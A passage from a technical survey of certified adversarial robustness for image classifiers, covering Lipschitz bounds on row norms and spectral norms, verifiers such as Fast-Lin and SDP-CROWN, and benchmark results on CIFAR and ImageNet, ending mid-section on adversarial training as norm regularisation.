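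Last-layer normalisation fixes the lengths by dividing each row by its own length before computing the logit:

logitᵢ = (wᵢ / ‖wᵢ‖2) · g(x) + bᵢ.

The normalised matrix has unit rows, so its 2→∞ norm is exactly 1, and the mixed-norm bound that switches from the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ∞ norm at the last layer gives a radius of margin / 2. Using row differences instead never gives a smaller radius, because two unit rows at angle θ are √(2 − 2 cos θ) = 2 sin(θ/2) apart, which is at most 2.

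| Angle between rows | Distance between rows | Radius for a lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 | 0.40 |
| 90° | √2, about 1.41 | 0.28 |
| 180° | 2 | 0.20 |

For example, suppose a network gives an image logits of 0.90 for "cat", 0.60 for "dog" and 0.48 for "truck", and the row for "cat" is at 60° to the row for "dog" and at 90° to the row for "truck". Dividing the lead of "cat" over each class by the distance between their rows gives 0.30 / 1 = 0.30 for "dog" and 0.42 / 1.41 = 0.297 for "truck". The certified radius is the smaller value, 0.297, so "truck" determines it although "dog" is the runner-up. This certifies the image at a budget of 72/255, or 0.282. Dividing the margin of 0.30 by √2 would give only 0.21, and dividing it by 2 would give 0.15.

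Small angles between rows do not by themselves make a classifier robust. Ignoring biases, a class's lead over a rival is the inner product of the features with the difference between the two classes' rows. For the same features, moving the rows closer together usually shrinks the lead, and the ratio of the lead to the distance between the rows depends only on the direction of their difference. Normalisation helps because these directions can be learned.

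With many classes, unit rows cannot all be much farther apart than orthogonal rows. For m unit rows, the average squared distance between two rows is at most 2m / (m − 1), which is 2.02 for 100 classes. The average distance is therefore at most 1.42, compared with 1.41 for an orthogonal layer.

A last layer with normalised rows needs the row-difference bound, because the spectral norm can give a certified radius that is much too small. If 100 unit rows all point the same way, their spectral norm is √100 = 10, even though the differences between them are zero. If every pair is at 60°, the spectral norm is still about 7.1, and the resulting radius, margin / (√2 × 7.1), is about a tenth of the radius from row differences. Keeping the earlier formula, margin / √2, would be unsafe, because the distance between two unit rows exceeds √2 when the angle between them is more than 90°. For two opposite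 rows, the formula would overstate the certified distance in feature space by about 41 per cent.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Singla and colleagues compared the two kinds of last layer in convolutional networks with 5 to 40 layers. For orthonormal rows, the row-difference bound equals margin / √2, so the older formula gives the same bound for the orthogonal networks. The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

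| Layers | CIFAR-10, orthogonal | CIFAR-10, normalised | CIFAR-100, orthogonal | CIFAR-100, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.18 | 59.58 | 27.86 | 31.93 |
| 10 | 60.86 | 61.08 | 29.39 | 33.32 |
| 15 | 61.36 | 61.94 | 28.81 | 33.52 |
| 20 | 61.87 | 61.44 | 29.34 | 33.48 |
| 25 | 60.17 | 61.21 | 28.59 | 32.87 |
| 30 | 59.06 | 58.97 | 28.74 | 32.82 |
| 35 | 58.50 | 59.05 | 28.34 | 32.10 |
| 40 | 54.39 | 58.27 | 28.00 | 29.71 |

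On CIFAR-100, every network improved, by 3.8 percentage points on average. On CIFAR-10, the average gain was 0.8 points, but it falls to 0.3 without the 40-layer network, and two of the other seven networks got slightly worse. The tables give one result per network and no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

Most of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from better classification. With 15 layers, plain accuracy rose by 4.80 points, from 42.92 to 47.72 per cent, and certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 4.71 points. The share of correct predictions the network could certify at this budget rose only from 67 to 70 per cent. At 108/255, certified accuracy rose from 10.73 to 13.76 per cent.

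The contrast between the two datasets could arise because orthogonality hurts more when there are many classes, or because CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class. A cleaner test would vary only the number of classes.

These budgets are small. An adversary who spreads a perturbation of length 36/255 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image can change each value by about 0.65 levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. With a budget of 108/255, the change is about two levels per value.

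The same paper also uses certificate regularisation to increase the numerator of the certificate directly. This subtracts a multiple of the certified radius from the training loss for each image the network classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, certificate regularisation and a new activation function together raised the 15-layer network's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 29.66 to 35.47 per cent, while plain accuracy fell by 0.29 points. With ten classes, training for larger margins therefore helped much more than changing the last layer.

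### Globally robust networks

The training program for Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's globally robust networks (2021) estimates each network's Lipschitz constants during training and trains the network to be robust according to those estimates, without requiring each layer to be 1-Lipschitz. The certifier later uses the same kind of constants to check individual predictions.

Tobler and colleagues describe the certificate. For each pair of classes i and j, the certifier computes a bound on how fast the difference between the two logits can change:

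Lᵢⱼ = S · ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖2,

where S is the product of the spectral norms of all the layers before the last. If S is 3 and two rows are 0.5 apart, for example, the bound is 1.5, and a lead of 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.2 against that rival. With 1-Lipschitz layers, S is at most 1, so the row difference alone is a valid bound.

None of these bounds depends on the image, so the certifier computes them once and stores them. To certify a prediction of class k at a budget of ε, it only has to check that marginⱼ > ε · Lₖⱼ for every other class j, which takes nine comparisons when there are ten classes.

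Training uses the estimates, so it can trade accuracy against certified radius without fixing any particular norm. However, the estimates can be too low, which does little harm in training but makes a certificate unsafe.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier for this kind of network in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks whether code meets its formal specification. They also found two flaws in Leino and colleagues' program besides its mishandling of small weights.

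One flaw is that the program certified outputs at any perturbation budget when all the logits were equal. The predicted class has no lead in such a tie, so a tiny perturbation may change the prediction. An adversary who knows the weights can use gradient descent to search for an input whose logits are all zero. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that this attack works on models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

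The other flaw comes from floating-point arithmetic, which computers normally use to approximate fractions. For networks with very small weights, rounding made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of 0, so any positive lead seemed to certify an unlimited radius.

Under the Dafny specification, the certifier may return "Certified" for a list of logits and a budget ε only if every input that produces those logits has the same predicted class as all inputs within Euclidean distance ε of it. The certifier doesn't need the input itself. Dafny checks the code against this specification, so the guarantee covers the program as well as the mathematics behind it.

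The proof follows the derivation of the row-difference bound and multiplies in the spectral norms of the earlier layers. The certifier then requires every lead to be strictly larger than ε times its bound, so a lead of zero always fails, which rules out the flaw with ties. To avoid rounding errors, the certifier stores numbers as exact fractions, but most square roots are irrational and cannot be stored this way. The specification can define a square root by its properties, but the program has to approximate it. For the bound on a row's length to be valid, this approximation must not be below the true value.

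The guarantee covers only fully connected ReLU networks, which the specification models without biases and in exact arithmetic. The software that normally runs a network rounds its results, so its logits can differ slightly from those in the proof. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. The proof guarantees that the certifier never reports more robustness than the modelled network has, but it does not tighten loose bounds, so useful radii still depend on training.

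### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent progress has mostly come from larger networks, better layers before the last, and losses that encourage larger margins. Lai and colleagues built a network called BRONet from matrices of the form

I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Such a matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. It therefore preserves length for any V with linearly independent columns. V can have few columns, which saves memory and computation.

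In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scale 1-Lipschitz networks to one and two billion parameters. Their optimiser keeps weight matrices orthogonal during updates, apart from small errors that it corrects at the end of each epoch. Instead of using convolutions, the network shifts some feature maps by one position. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes the convolution a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

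The table compares these networks with the 20-layer network that Singla and colleagues trained with certificate regularisation. All values are percentages, and none of the networks were trained on extra generated images.

| Dataset | Network | Plain accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Singla and colleagues | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
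| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Singla and colleagues | 47.8 | 34.8 | 23.7 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

Singla and colleagues normalise the last layer of their network on CIFAR-100 and use the row-difference certificate. On CIFAR-10, where normalisation brought no consistent gain, they use an orthogonal last layer and the certificate margin / √2.

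For BRONet, Lai and colleagues give the radius as margin / (√2 L), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Hu and colleagues split an N-class problem into N − 1 two-class problems, divide each score by a bound on its own Lipschitz constant, and take the smallest result. This allows a different constant for each rival class, as the row-difference bound does. Neither paper's main text specifies the constraint on the last weight matrix. That constraint matters for the BRONet formula because L has to include the last layer. If that layer had unit rows at arbitrary angles, a bound based on its spectral norm could be as large as √N, and the row-difference bound would then give a much larger radius.

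On CIFAR-10 at 108/255, an earlier network with almost orthogonal layers certifies more test images than LipNeXt, 49.0 per cent, although its plain accuracy is only 71.6 per cent. On ImageNet, the LipNeXt model in the table has two billion parameters, while BRONet has 86 million. When Lai and colleagues added two million generated images to BRONet's training data, its certified accuracy at 36/255 rose to 40.7 per cent, half a point below LipNeXt's result without such data.

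LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at an ℓ2 budget of 1, which is common in work on randomised smoothing. At that budget, a separately trained LipNeXt model certifies 22.4 per cent of ImageNet test images, compared with 14.2 per cent for LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network. The LipNeXt model's accuracy on unperturbed images is 41.0 per cent.

Generated images also help on the smaller datasets. With them, a LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters certifies 81.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images and 55.2 per cent of CIFAR-100 test images at 36/255. At 108/255, the figures are 55.8 and 28.3 per cent.

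Lai and colleagues also tested how much the earlier layers matter by training similar networks with seven kinds of convolutional layer, using the same loss and extra data. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 47.4 to 49.1 per cent. This 1.7-point gap is smaller than the roughly four points that most of Singla and colleagues' networks gained from normalising the last layer. The networks and training data differ too much for a precise comparison, but the last layer clearly matters when there are many classes.

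The training loss also made a difference. Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a limited Lipschitz constant cannot enlarge the margin for every image at once. Their logit annealing loss therefore gives less weight to images that already have a large margin, leaving more of the network's capacity for the others. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation added, and 0.284 with the new loss. On ImageNet, the loss accounted for 1.3 of the 2.3 points by which BRONet improved on LiResNet at 36/255.

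The main alternative for ℓ2 budgets is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the predictions. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches. Smoothing works with any base classifier, but it needs many runs per image and its certificates hold only with high probability. A Lipschitz certificate takes one run without sampling, but the network has to be trained for it.

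## How do row norms bound what each neuron can do?

The length of a neuron's row of weights limits how far its input can move, and a certifier can use this limit to prove that a ReLU never switches on or off within the budget. It can then treat the neuron as linear or leave it out, which often gives a better bound than one that must hold for every image. However, this approach is weakened by bounding each neuron separately, because an ℓ2 budget limits all the changes together.

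### Which neurons can switch

Neuron i in the first layer receives the value zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is row i of the weight matrix W. A perturbation δ changes this value by wᵢ·δ, so under an ℓ2 budget of ε it stays between

zᵢ − ε‖wᵢ‖2 and zᵢ + ε‖wᵢ‖2.

If pixel values have no limits, the adversary can reach both ends of the interval by moving the input a distance ε along the row wᵢ, forwards or backwards. The half-width of the interval is ε‖wᵢ‖2, and the largest half-width in the layer is ε‖W‖2→∞.

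For a ReLU, there are three cases:

- If the lower end is at least 0, the neuron is always on, and its output equals its input.
- If the upper end is at most 0, the neuron is always off, and its output is 0.
- If the interval has 0 in its interior, the neuron is uncertain.

A first-layer neuron is fixed (always on or always off) exactly when |zᵢ| ≥ ε‖wᵢ‖2. The ratio |zᵢ| / ‖wᵢ‖2 is the distance from the image to the nearest point where the neuron switches. Doubling the neuron's weights and bias doubles both zᵢ and ‖wᵢ‖2 and leaves this distance unchanged, so a small row norm alone does not keep a neuron fixed.

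If every |zᵢ| is at least ε‖W‖2→∞, no perturbation of size up to ε can switch any neuron in the layer on or off. A network with one hidden layer is then linear over all such perturbations, so the exact distance formula for linear classifiers applies for any distance up to ε.

### An example with two neurons

An example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs, one output and no biases. The first weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the second has the single row (1, −1). The input is x = (1, 0.2), and the perturbation budget is ε = 0.5.

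The hidden neurons receive 1.2 and 0.8. Both rows have length √2, so both half-widths are 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.707. The intervals run from 0.49 to 1.91 and from 0.09 to 1.51, so both neurons stay on for every perturbation within the budget. The output is then (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which starts at 0.4 and can change by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1.

A certifier that passes only the two intervals to the output layer gets a larger bound. The output is the difference between the two hidden values, each of which can move by 0.707, so the bound is 1.414. But no single perturbation can raise the first neuron by 0.707 and lower the second by 0.707. The first neuron rises fastest along (1, 1) and the second falls fastest along (−1, 1). These directions are at right angles, so a perturbation that moves one neuron by the full 0.707 leaves the other unchanged. The perturbation (0, 0.5) increases the output the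 most, by 1, because it raises the first neuron by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5.

Replacing the ℓ2 ball with a box at the input loosens the bound further. The smallest box around the ball lets each input change by 0.5 independently, so its corners are √2 times as far from x as the budget allows. Each hidden value can move by 1, which is 0.5 times the ℓ1 norm of its row. The second neuron's interval becomes −0.2 to 1.8, so that neuron is uncertain. With these intervals, the output can fall from 0.4 to 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6, a change of 2.

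### Intervals in deeper layers

To bound how much a neuron's output can change in a deeper layer, we need to bound how far the previous layer's outputs can move. There are two simple ways to do this.

One way to bound a neuron's range is to track an ℓ2 ball around the previous layer's clean outputs. The perturbed outputs stay within a distance ρ of the clean ones, where ρ is ε times the product of the spectral norms of the layers up to that point. The half-width of the neuron's range is then ρ times the ℓ2 norm of its weight row. This is the mixed-norm bound for the part of the network that ends at this neuron.

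The other is interval arithmetic, which multiplies the half-width of each incoming value by the absolute weight on it and adds up the results.

Neither the ball nor intervals always give the tighter bound. In the example, the ball reaching the output layer has radius √2 × 0.5 = 0.707 and the output row has length √2, so the ball gives the exact bound of 1, while intervals give 1.414. If the input is instead (0.2, 1), the hidden neurons receive 1.2 and −0.8, and the second stays off under every allowed perturbation. Intervals then give 0.707, which is exact, but the ball still gives 1 because the spectral norms do not depend on the input.

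In either case, a neuron is labelled fixed if 0 is not in the interior of its interval, as in the first layer. The test is no longer exact, because a deeper neuron that is in fact fixed may be labelled uncertain when its interval is too wide.

### Fast-Lin and the convex outer bound

A more accurate method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the image. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, do this with an algorithm called Fast-Lin. It replaces every uncertain ReLU by two parallel lines that enclose it. If the neuron's input y lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

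u/(u − l) · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

For an interval from −1 to 3, both lines have slope 0.75, and the upper line is 0.75 higher. The lines coincide if the neuron is always on, with slope 1, or always off, with slope 0.

Because the two lines have the same slope, each layer of ReLUs acts as a fixed diagonal matrix plus a bounded offset. Multiplying these matrices with the weights bounds every later neuron above and below by linear functions of the image with the same gradient a. Over the ℓ2 ball, the maximum change in each function from its value at the center is ε‖a‖2. Since a is a row of a product of matrices, weights that cancel between layers reduce its norm. In the example with both neurons on, a is (0, 2) and Fast-Lin gives the exact bound of 1.

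The algorithm uses the first layer's row lengths to compute that layer's intervals, uses those intervals to get the slopes needed for the second layer's intervals, and continues this way through the network. At the last layer, it can use the difference between two classes' rows. A binary search finds the largest ε at which the predicted class still leads.

The bound is less accurate when a perturbation can switch a neuron on or off. At x = (1, 0.2) with a budget of 0.8, the example's second neuron can switch off. Fast-Lin then bounds the drop in the output by 1.65, while the true maximum is 1.6. The product of the spectral norms gives this maximum exactly.

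On ordinary trained networks, though, Fast-Lin certified larger radii than the product did. The table gives average certified ℓ2 radii over 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen target class, for networks with 1,024 or 2,048 neurons per layer. The last column gives the average size of the perturbations an attack found, which is an upper limit on any certificate.

| Dataset and layers | Product of norms | Fast-Lin | Attack |
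|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 | 0.402 | 0.633 | 1.88 |
| MNIST, 3 | 0.102 | 0.439 | 2.04 |
| MNIST, 4 | 0.177 | 0.189 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 | 0.0003 | 0.059 | 0.97 |

Fast-Lin's radius is a third of the attack's for two layers but only about a twentieth for six. Solving a linear program for each bound gave a somewhat larger radius on the two-layer network, 0.752, but took 195 seconds per image instead of 0.13. Some gap is unavoidable for any fast method. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one for a network with n neurons.

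Wong and Kolter's convex outer bound, also from 2018, replaces the bent graph of each uncertain ReLU with the triangle between that graph and the straight line joining its two ends. The outputs that these triangles allow form a convex set containing every output an adversary can produce. Finding the worst point of this set is a convex problem, and any feasible solution of its dual gives a valid bound, so a program can stop before reaching the optimum. Weng and colleagues report that, for a particular dual solution, Wong and Kolter's procedure for bounding each layer is the same as Fast-Lin's.

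Wong and Kolter used their bound for training. For each rival class, the bound gives the most an adversary can reduce the true class's lead. Subtracting these amounts from the corresponding leads gives worst-case logits, and the cross-entropy loss on these is at least as large as the loss under any allowed attack. Reducing this loss therefore makes the network easier to certify as well as more accurate.

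### Box constraint propagation

Bounding every layer this way is slow during training. *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) combines the two faster methods, the ℓ2 ball and interval arithmetic, into a method called box constraint propagation.

For each neuron, they compute one interval from the row length and the radius of the ball, and another by interval arithmetic. Both are valid, so the true value lies where they overlap. (The formula printed in the paper takes the larger upper end and the smaller lower end. This gives an interval that contains both, which is valid but wider than the overlap that the text describes.)

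The features entering the last layer therefore lie in both a ball and a box. The lead over a rival class is a linear function of these features, and its gradient c is the difference between the two classes' rows. With only the ball, the worst point is reached by a step of length ρ in the direction opposite c, which gives the row-difference certificate. If this point lies outside the box, the algorithm improves the bound as follows.

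1. Move every coordinate that is outside the box back to the nearest side.
2. Lengthen the step in the remaining coordinates until the point is on the surface of the ball again.
3. Repeat until no coordinate is outside the box.

Lee and colleagues prove that this reaches the worst point in fewer steps than there are features. On their trained networks, adding the box reduced the possible loss of lead by an average of 55 per cent on MNIST, 46 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 25 per cent on Tiny ImageNet.

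They also compared training methods on the same CIFAR-10 network, which has six convolutional and two fully connected layers, at a budget of 36/255. The values are percentages.

| Training method | What it tracks | Plain accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | boxes | 33.0 | 23.4 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | balls | 63.1 | 38.1 |
| Convex outer bound | linear bounds | 60.1 | 50.9 |
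| Box constraint propagation | balls and boxes | 65.7 | 51.3 |

Box constraint propagation, which uses both balls and boxes, gave far better results than using either shape alone. Its advantages over the convex outer bound are mainly speed and accuracy on unperturbed images. An epoch of training took 57 seconds instead of 1,369, but the convex bound certified slightly more images on the two other CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison. On Tiny ImageNet, box constraint propagation certified 20.1 per cent of test images. The methods that used only balls or only boxes learned to give every image the same label, and the convex outer bound needed too much computation.

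The spectral norms come from power iteration, so the certificates are only as reliable as its estimates.

### Local Lipschitz bounds

Box constraint propagation still gives every image the same ball radius. A local Lipschitz bound can make that radius smaller because it only has to hold near one image. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compute such a bound in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) by leaving out the neurons whose outputs the perturbation cannot change.

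If a neuron's output is constant within the budget, its row in one weight matrix and its column in the next have no effect on how the network's output changes. Huang and colleagues delete both and multiply the spectral norms of the smaller matrices. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so this local bound is never worse than the global one. They identify the constant neurons from intervals computed by box constraint propagation, which uses row lengths, but the bound itself uses spectral norms.

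When the input in the example is (0.2, 1), the second hidden neuron stays off under every allowed perturbation. Deleting it leaves the row (1, 1) in the first layer and the single weight 1 in the second. The product of the norms falls from 2 to √2, and the bound on the output change falls from 1 to 0.707, which is the exact maximum.

Neurons that are always on still pass changes through, so the method cannot delete them. To make more neurons constant, Huang and colleagues cap each ReLU at a maximum value that the network learns, and add a loss term that is lower when the neurons' inputs stay below zero or above the cap. In their trained networks, the method could delete more than 45 per cent of rows and columns.

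On the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, this raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 51.3 to 54.3 per cent and plain accuracy from 65.7 to 70.7 per cent. Most of the gain depended on training with the local bound. When Huang and colleagues applied the bound to a network already trained with box constraint propagation, certified accuracy rose only to 51.8 per cent. With MaxMin activations, their method reached 60.7 per cent, against 59.2 per cent for a network with orthogonal layers. Elsewhere, gains ranged from 5.7 points over a globally robust network on MNIST to less than one point on Tiny ImageNet with ReLU.

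The network trained with the local bound had more neurons that could vary than the one trained with box constraint propagation, but its local Lipschitz bound was smaller. Huang and colleagues infer that training shuts off the neurons that contribute most to the bound and leaves the others free to help with classification.

A local bound requires separate power iterations for each image. This is practical at test time because only 13.8 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images needed one. The global bound certified 51.0 per cent, and the other 35.2 per cent were misclassified or successfully attacked.

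The number of iterations matters more in training. With two iterations from a random starting vector, the network reached 76.7 per cent plain accuracy but only 0.5 per cent certified accuracy. Ten iterations raised certified accuracy to 51.6 per cent, and two iterations from the vector saved in the previous epoch gave 54.3 per cent. If the estimates are consistently too low, training can reduce them without reducing the norms.

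*Adversarial Robustness of Sparse Local Lipschitz Predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) analyses a similar effect for a wider class of models, in which small changes to the input leave part of the internal representation at zero. In the example network, the second neuron stays off within a distance of 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.566 from the input (0.2, 1). Within that distance, the output changes at a rate of at most √2, but beyond it only the global bound of 2 is guaranteed to hold.

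Suppose the output, 1.2, is the lead of the predicted class. The local rate is valid only up to a radius of 0.566, so it certifies 0.566 rather than the full 1.2/√2 = 0.849. The global rate certifies 1.2/2 = 0.6, which is slightly better. If the lead were only 0.7, the local rate would certify 0.495 and the global rate 0.35. Leaving out neurons therefore helps most when a perturbation large enough to erase the lead, at the local rate, is still too small to switch any of them back on.

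Not everyone agrees that local bounds of this kind are worth the computation. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, argue that it is unclear whether they have any advantage over other local methods, which can be more accurate at a similar cost. For training, they prefer a better global bound. Theirs uses the fact that a ReLU is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. For two layers, this gives

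½‖W₂W₁‖2 + ½‖W₂‖2‖W₁‖2,

which is never larger than the usual product and can be half as large if the layers cancel. This happens in the earlier network with four equal unit rows followed by (½, ½, −½, −½), where the bound falls from 2 to 1, although the true constant is 0.

### What current verifiers use

Current verifiers still rely on per-neuron intervals and the test for fixed neurons, but for ℓ2 budgets the best results on large networks come from adding a ball for each layer. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several current verifiers. α-CROWN, which descends from Fast-Lin, tunes the slope of the lower line for each uncertain ReLU. β-CROWN also splits uncertain neurons into "on" and "off" cases and bounds each case separately. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add constraints that rule out impossible combinations.

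These programs work well for ℓ∞ budgets, where the allowed perturbations already form a box. For an ℓ2 budget, they build linear bounds that are valid on a box around the ball, then find the worst case of those bounds over the ball itself. The box's corners are √n times as far from the input as the budget allows, so the bounds can be much too loose.

A simple example is the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on a ball of radius 1 around zero. Both neurons are uncertain, and the linear lower bound has slope −½ in each input. On the box that encloses the ball, the bound needs a constant of −1 because both inputs can reach the ends of their intervals at once. They can't do this on the ball, so a constant of about −0.707 is enough.

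SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but recomputes the constants for a ball, using a formula derived by semidefinite programming that has one extra parameter per layer. For a single layer of n neurons and a ball centred on zero, the new constant depends on the ℓ2 norm of a vector instead of its ℓ1 norm, making it up to √n times smaller. At deeper layers, the ball's radius can be ε times the product of the spectral norms of the preceding layers, as in box constraint propagation.

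The next table gives certified accuracy on 200 images, in per cent. The "splitting" column shows the best result from β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN or BICCOS. The "Lipschitz product" is the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms and the length of the row difference in the last layer. The last column is the share of images on which an attack failed, so certified accuracy cannot exceed it.

| Network and ℓ2 budget | α-CROWN | Splitting | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN | Attack limit |
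|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 1.5 | 41 | 29 | 32.5 | 54 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 24/255 | 0 | 3 | 33 | 49.5 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 24.5 | 36 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 2.5 | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

On the four convolutional networks, even the plain Lipschitz product beat every verifier that relied on boxes. On the largest one, computing the Lipschitz constant took 1.2 seconds in total, while the splitting methods took nearly five minutes per image. On the small fully connected network, splitting did better than SDP-CROWN. A full semidefinite program certified 53 per cent on that network, but it took about 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the others.

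Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small spectral norms, which gives the Lipschitz product an advantage. On the ordinary networks that Weng and colleagues tested, the comparison had the opposite result. SDP-CROWN's lead over the Lipschitz product is more informative, since both methods benefited from the small norms.

Unlike Huang and colleagues, SDP-CROWN does not shrink its matrices by deleting neurons that are always off. Such a neuron gets a slope of 0 and drops out of the linear bound, but the standard formula for the ball radii still uses the full spectral norms. Deleting these neurons before computing the radii would also be valid, and could make the balls smaller but never larger.

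## What does adversarial training have to do with this norm?

Adversarial training fits a model to inputs that an attack has changed to raise the loss. For linear models, this is the same as ordinary training with a norm of the weights built into the loss. If the loss is the largest change in any output, that norm is the row norm. A theorem extends the link to ReLU networks, but only for perturbations too small to turn any ReLU on or off and for a loss other than cross-entropy. Experiments on image classifiers support a similar link for the spectral norm of the Jacobian near each image. The norms of individual layers are a poorer guide to robustness, because robust networks can have layers with large norms.

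### Linear classifiers

In a linear classifier with two classes, let w be the difference between the two weight rows, so that w·x + b is the lead of the first class over the second. Let y be +1 if the first class is correct and −1 if the second is. The lead of the correct class is then y(w·x + b). As in the exact distance formula, the worst perturbation of Euclidean length ε lowers this lead by ε‖w‖2. For any loss that falls as the lead grows, adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

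loss(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖2).

The norm is inside the loss, so its effect depends on the example. Support vector machines, for instance, use a loss that is zero once the lead reaches 1, so an example whose lead stays above 1 under the worst perturbation adds no penalty. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) linked robustness and regularisation for support vector machines. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* cites this result alongside similar ones for linear regression.

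Adversarial training doesn't always make the weights smaller. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with one example at +1 and one of the other class at −1. The classifier has a weight c ≥ 0 and no bias, so the worst-case lead is c(1 − ε) for both examples. With ε = 0.5, the lead is c/2, so a larger weight always reduces the cross-entropy loss, and training can increase the weight without limit. With ε = 1.5, the lead is −c/2, and the best weight is zero.

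With more than two classes, the relevant quantities are the distances between the rows of W, as in the row-difference bound. When the loss measures the largest change in any output instead of whether the prediction is right, the penalty is exactly ε times the row norm, ε‖W‖2→∞.

### Linear regression

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, study models that predict a number y as x·β. If the error is e = y − x·β, an adversary can add at most ε‖β‖* to its size. Here ‖β‖* is the dual norm, which is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget. The worst squared error is

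(|e| + ε‖β‖*)² = e² + 2ε|e| · ‖β‖* + ε²‖β‖*².

With an ℓ2 budget, the last term is the penalty of ridge regression, which keeps weights small. With an ℓ∞ budget, the formula resembles the Lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm and sets some weights to exactly zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget gave almost the same weights as the Lasso over a range of penalty strengths.

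The middle term penalizes small errors more than ordinary least squares does, because it grows in proportion to |e| instead of its square. This matters when a model has more weights than data points and can fit the data exactly. If the data points are linearly independent, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training gives the exact fit whose weights have the smallest dual norm, and that this solution is the same for every budget up to a threshold.

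For a single data point x = (3, 4) with y = 10 and an ℓ2 budget, the threshold is the length of x, which is 5. Below it, the trained weights are (1.2, 1.6), the shortest vector with x·β = 10. Above it, they are zero, because each unit of length in the weight vector reduces the error by at most 5 but lets an attack add more than 5. With several data points, there can be a range of budgets for which the weights neither fit the data exactly nor equal zero. Ridge regression also shrinks the weights as its penalty grows, but they don't reach zero at any finite penalty.

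A small parameter norm protects a model only against attacks whose size is limited in the matching norm. For the model that fits the training data exactly with the smallest ℓ2 parameter norm, Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the extra error under ℓ∞ attacks grows with the square root of the number of features.

The norm of β becomes a separate term outside the loss if the adversary has a single limit for the whole data set. Suppose the adversary adds a matrix Δ to the matrix of all inputs, chosen to enlarge each error in proportion to its size. If λ is the limit on the appropriate operator norm of Δ, the length of the error vector grows by exactly λ times a norm of β. When that norm is the ℓ1 norm, minimising the original length plus this increase is the square-root Lasso.

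All these regression models have a single output, so β is a matrix with one row, and its spectral norm equals its row norm. The results link adversarial training to the size of the weights, but they cannot show which of the two norms matters when there are several outputs.

### The theorem for ReLU networks

Roth and colleagues extend the link to networks with several outputs. Their theorem concerns projected gradient ascent, the standard way to find perturbations during training. Each step moves the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest and then projects it back to the nearest point within the budget. The theorem states that, with an ℓp budget and an ℓq loss, this is equivalent to penalising the p→q norm of the Jacobian J at each training input. It requires four conditions:

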